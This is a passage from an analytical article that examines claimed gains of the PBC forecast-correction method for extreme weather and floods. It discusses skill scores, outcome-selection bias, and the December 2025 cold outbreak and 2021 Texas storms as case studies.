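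In week 4, PBC improved forecasts of extremes in 96% of grid cells for precipitation, 90% for pressure and 85% for temperature. These shares are slightly lower than those for the full range of outcomes, especially for temperature.

A reliable forecast would have a skill of about 0.11 if, over 1,000 weeks, it gave extreme heat a 30% chance in 74 weeks and a 3% chance in the other 926. Extreme heat would occur in 50 of those weeks, 22 of them after the higher forecast and 28 after the lower one. The higher forecast is six times the usual 5% risk, but extreme heat would not follow most of these warnings, and more than half of the extremes would occur without one. At debiased ECMWF's skill of 0.07, a reliable forecast that gave warnings equally often could put the chance at only about 25%.

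Warming probably accounts for part of the heat score. If the average week is a third of a standard deviation warmer than the thresholds imply, as in the earlier temperature example, about 9% of weeks exceed a threshold that only 5% were meant to exceed. A constant 9% forecast would then have a skill of 0.02. As with the full range of outcomes, warming explains less of PBC's lead than of either forecast's score.

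Lapointe's list of significant week 3 gains doesn't include extreme cold, although Cohen told Winn that PBC improves predictions of cold spells. The omission doesn't show that PBC made cold forecasts worse. The two events most often used to illustrate PBC's value, the Texas storms of 2021 and a cold outbreak in December 2025, were both cold extremes, so a figure for cold would be more relevant than the 51% gain for heat.

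The April 2026 version of the paper used a much looser definition of extreme, counting the top and bottom fifths, which each cover about ten weeks a year. By that definition, PBC's week 4 gains over debiased ECMWF were 44 to 54% for temperature, 35 to 95% for pressure and more than 100% for precipitation. The revised definition is closer to what people mean by extreme weather, but it is still a poor test of how well PBC forecasts events that a region sees once in 50 years. Twenty years of hindcasts and observations contain too few of those events to train or test a correction.

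In the April results for the lowest and highest fifths, raw ECMWF forecasts of temperature and pressure were worse than climatology, while the routine correction gave positive skill. Cohen's statement to Lapointe that earlier bias corrections made forecasts of extreme weather worse is therefore too broad, though it fits the flood results better.

### The flood test

Guan and colleagues took their flood records from the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System, an international catalogue that rates events green, orange or red. They used floods that began between January 2016 and May 2026 on a day that matched the start of an ECMWF forecast week. This gave 2,435 events for week 3 and 2,428 for week 4. At each lead time, 88 events were rated orange or red, which the team calls severe. Lapointe describes these as floods that killed more than 100 people or displaced at least 80,000.

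For each flood, the team drew a box extending 10 degrees of latitude and longitude in every direction from the flood's center. They scored the forecast probability that rainfall in the box's cells would be in the top 5% for the week beginning on the day the flood started.

PBC raised the raw ensemble's skill by 76 to 92% across all floods and by 86 to 150% for severe ones, while the routine correction mostly lowered it. One likely reason is that the routine correction does not account for imprecision in the observed thresholds, as in the test of ordinary rain forecasts. This imprecision matters at least as much for extremes, because a threshold that 5% of weeks should exceed may easily be exceeded by 2% or 8%.

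The test covers heavy rain across a region, but floods also depend on wet soil, melting snow and how dams are managed. A river may also flood after several days of rain, some of which fell before the scored week began.

The statistical test is weaker than the block bootstrap the team used for the global scores, because they drew floods one at a time, as if each were independent. But a single weather system can flood several countries, and two floods 500 km apart from north to south share more than three-quarters of their boxes. The data therefore contain fewer than 2,435 independent cases, and the true uncertainty is larger than calculated. This is a bigger concern for the 88 severe floods, where a few large weather systems could strongly influence the result.

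The test also gives more weight to recent years, because only floods that began on a Monday or Friday were eligible until July 2023, and floods that began on any day were eligible after that. If floods were equally common throughout the test period, more than half of the events would come from the last three years.

The April version used a smaller flood test, which covered 543 events from 2022 to 2024 and targeted the top fifth of rainfall. Both raw and debiased ECMWF routinely scored below climatology in that test, but the raw ensemble has positive skill in the revised one. The change in scoring may explain much of this difference. The earlier test calculated skill for each flood and averaged the results, while the revised test pools the errors across floods before calculating skill.

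Averaging skill scores can let one bad forecast outweigh many good ones. For example, if a forecast gives every cell in a box a 30% chance of rainfall in the top fifth, and half the cells get it, the forecast's skill is 0.15. If none do, climatology's error is very small and the forecast's skill is −1.25, which is enough to cancel eight of those successes. The pooled score largely avoids this, so the revised result is more trustworthy in that respect.

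### Choosing cases because a flood happened

Both versions select weeks by their outcome, which can reward a forecast for overstating the chance of extreme weather. If researchers scored a single cell only in weeks when extreme rain fell, a forecast that gave a 100% chance of extreme rain every week would get the best possible score. Its false alarms would not count against it, because the weeks without extreme rain would be left out.

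Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated the problem with 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster knew everything that was predictable about each outcome. A second always predicted the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", had the same knowledge as the first but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Their mean squared errors were:

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
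|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist was by far the worst overall but scored best when only the highest outcomes counted. The same happened when the forecasters gave probabilities. Lerch and colleagues found that this reversal disappears when the outcome is highly predictable, because a good forecaster then predicts most extremes. In the simulation, the predictable part had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcome. Week 3 correlations are usually much lower, so subseasonal forecasts are especially prone to this problem.

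*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives an example from supermarkets. Sales forecasts are never negative, so the forecasts for items that sold no units on a given day were all above zero and look too high in hindsight, even if the forecaster got every probability right. In the same way, good forecasts for weeks that ended in floods will look too dry.

The selection is much milder in the flood test than in the simulation because the test uses large boxes. At the equator, a box covers about 4.9 million square kilometers, more than half the area of the contiguous United States, and contains up to about 180 grid cells. Heavy rain that floods one river basin may miss most of those cells, so a forecast that predicted extreme rain everywhere would do very badly.

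A small bias toward extreme rain can still raise a forecast's skill in the flood test. Suppose that extreme rain falls in 10% of the cells in flood boxes, instead of the usual 5%. A forecast that gives a 10% chance everywhere, every week, contains no information about when or where heavy rain will fall, but it would have a skill of 0.03 in the flood test. Over all weeks, its skill would be −0.05.

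The test can also exaggerate the value of a valid correction. If a model gives extreme rain an average chance of 4% when the right figure is 5%, raising every forecast by one percentage point adds 0.002 to its skill over all weeks but 0.012 in the flood boxes. If the model is too wet and PBC lowers its probabilities, the selection makes PBC's benefit look smaller than it is.

So the direction of the raw ensemble's bias matters. The routine correction also moves the average chance of extreme rain toward its long-run frequency. If that shift were the main way to gain skill in the flood test, both corrections should have benefited, but the routine one mostly lost skill. This counts against the idea that PBC did better only by raising the chance of extreme rain, though the routine correction's trouble with thresholds could have hidden a gain from the shift.

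The global scores for extreme precipitation are stronger evidence because they cover every test week, whether or not heavy rain fell, and so count false alarms in full. PBC still improved the forecasts on these scores. Scoring all cases at a high threshold is also a simple form of the remedy that Lerch and colleagues discuss, which is to give extreme values extra weight without selecting cases by their outcome. In their simulation, the best possible forecaster again ranked first under such weighted scores.

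PBC therefore very likely improves forecasts of the heavy rain that leads to floods, but the gains of 76 to 150% are poor estimates of how much. A better estimate would come from scoring the same boxes in the same season of other years, including those without a flood. The team could also group the forecasts by the probability they gave, as Tichy recommends, and check how often extreme rain followed in each group.

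### The cold outbreak of December 2025

On 20 November 2025, MicroDuet, the team's competition entry, issued a week 4 temperature forecast that pointed to severe cold in the eastern United States in mid-December. Guan and colleagues report that the cold arrived and that the debiased ECMWF forecast had missed it.

The forecast was public before the event, which makes the example more convincing than one found by searching old forecasts for a success. Dobkin (2025), in *Parts of the US could see 'extreme' cold*, quotes a November post by Cohen about the team's AI model. The model predicted that the world's largest area of likely extreme cold would stretch from the Canadian Plains to the US East Coast in the third week of December.

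However, other forecasters also expected cold. SAN's *Winter is coming*, a news report from November, describes a strong consensus among meteorologists that December would be especially cold, partly because of a weakened polar vortex, the ring of winds around the Arctic. According to CNN (2025), Amy Butler of the US weather agency NOAA thought another burst of cold could reach North America by mid-December. Butler said this around 1 December, well after MicroDuet's forecast, when the cold was easier to predict. Even so, comparing MicroDuet only with debiased ECMWF makes its success look more exceptional than it was.

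The forecast's timing was good but perhaps not perfect. Week 4 ran from 15 to 21 December. JAMSTEC's *Cold spell occuring from December 12 2025 to December 16 2025*, a record from a Japanese research agency, describes five days averaging 11.2 °C below normal in an area centered on Wisconsin. Only the last two fell in week 4. Two such days and five normal ones would make the week about 3 °C colder than usual, which in a continental winter might put it in the coldest fifth but not the coldest twentieth. The record covers a small area, and the cold may have lasted longer farther east.

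The example also does not isolate what PBC contributed. Half of MicroDuet's temperature forecast starts from PoET, a neural network that may have supplied the cold signal. Martinovich (2026) writes in *Decoding the Arctic to predict winter weather* that the winning model also used Arctic diagnostics that Cohen had refined over decades. The published PBC algorithms do not use these diagnostics as input.

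Even a perfect forecast of this outbreak would prove little without a count of the times MicroDuet predicted extreme cold that never came. If the world's land were divided into 30 regions, weekly forecasts for the 26 weeks of autumn and winter would give 780 regional forecasts. If a model with no skill warned of extreme cold in a tenth of them, and such cold occurred 5% of the time, about four of its 78 warnings would be correct by luck, and any of those four would look impressive on a map.

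One miss is equally weak evidence about debiased ECMWF. In the earlier example with chances of 30% and 3%, a reliable and fairly skillful forecast gave no warning of 28 out of 50 extremes. A fair comparison would take every week in which each model gave a high chance of extreme cold and count how often the cold followed. ECMWF publishes the competition forecasts, so anyone can make this comparison.

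### The Texas storms

Winn and Lapointe both introduce PBC with the Texas storms of February 2021. Neither claims that PBC would have predicted the storms, and Guan and colleagues report no forecast of them, but readers could easily get the impression that it would have.

The team could check this without new data, because the week beginning Monday, 15 February 2021 is one of the 939 target dates in the nine-year test. The week 4 forecast for that week went out on 21 January and the week 3 forecast on 28 January. Reporting the probability that PBC gave to extreme cold in Texas in those two forecasts would make the example concrete, though it would still be a single case chosen for its outcome.

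A warning could have been useful even if it gave severe cold a probability well below 50%. Suppose that moving extra natural gas into place costs $1 million and prevents $5 million in losses if severe cold arrives. Moving the gas then saves money on average whenever the chance of such cold is above 20%. An operator who acted on ten reliable forecasts of 30% would spend $10 million and prevent about $15 million in losses, although the cold would arrive only about three times.
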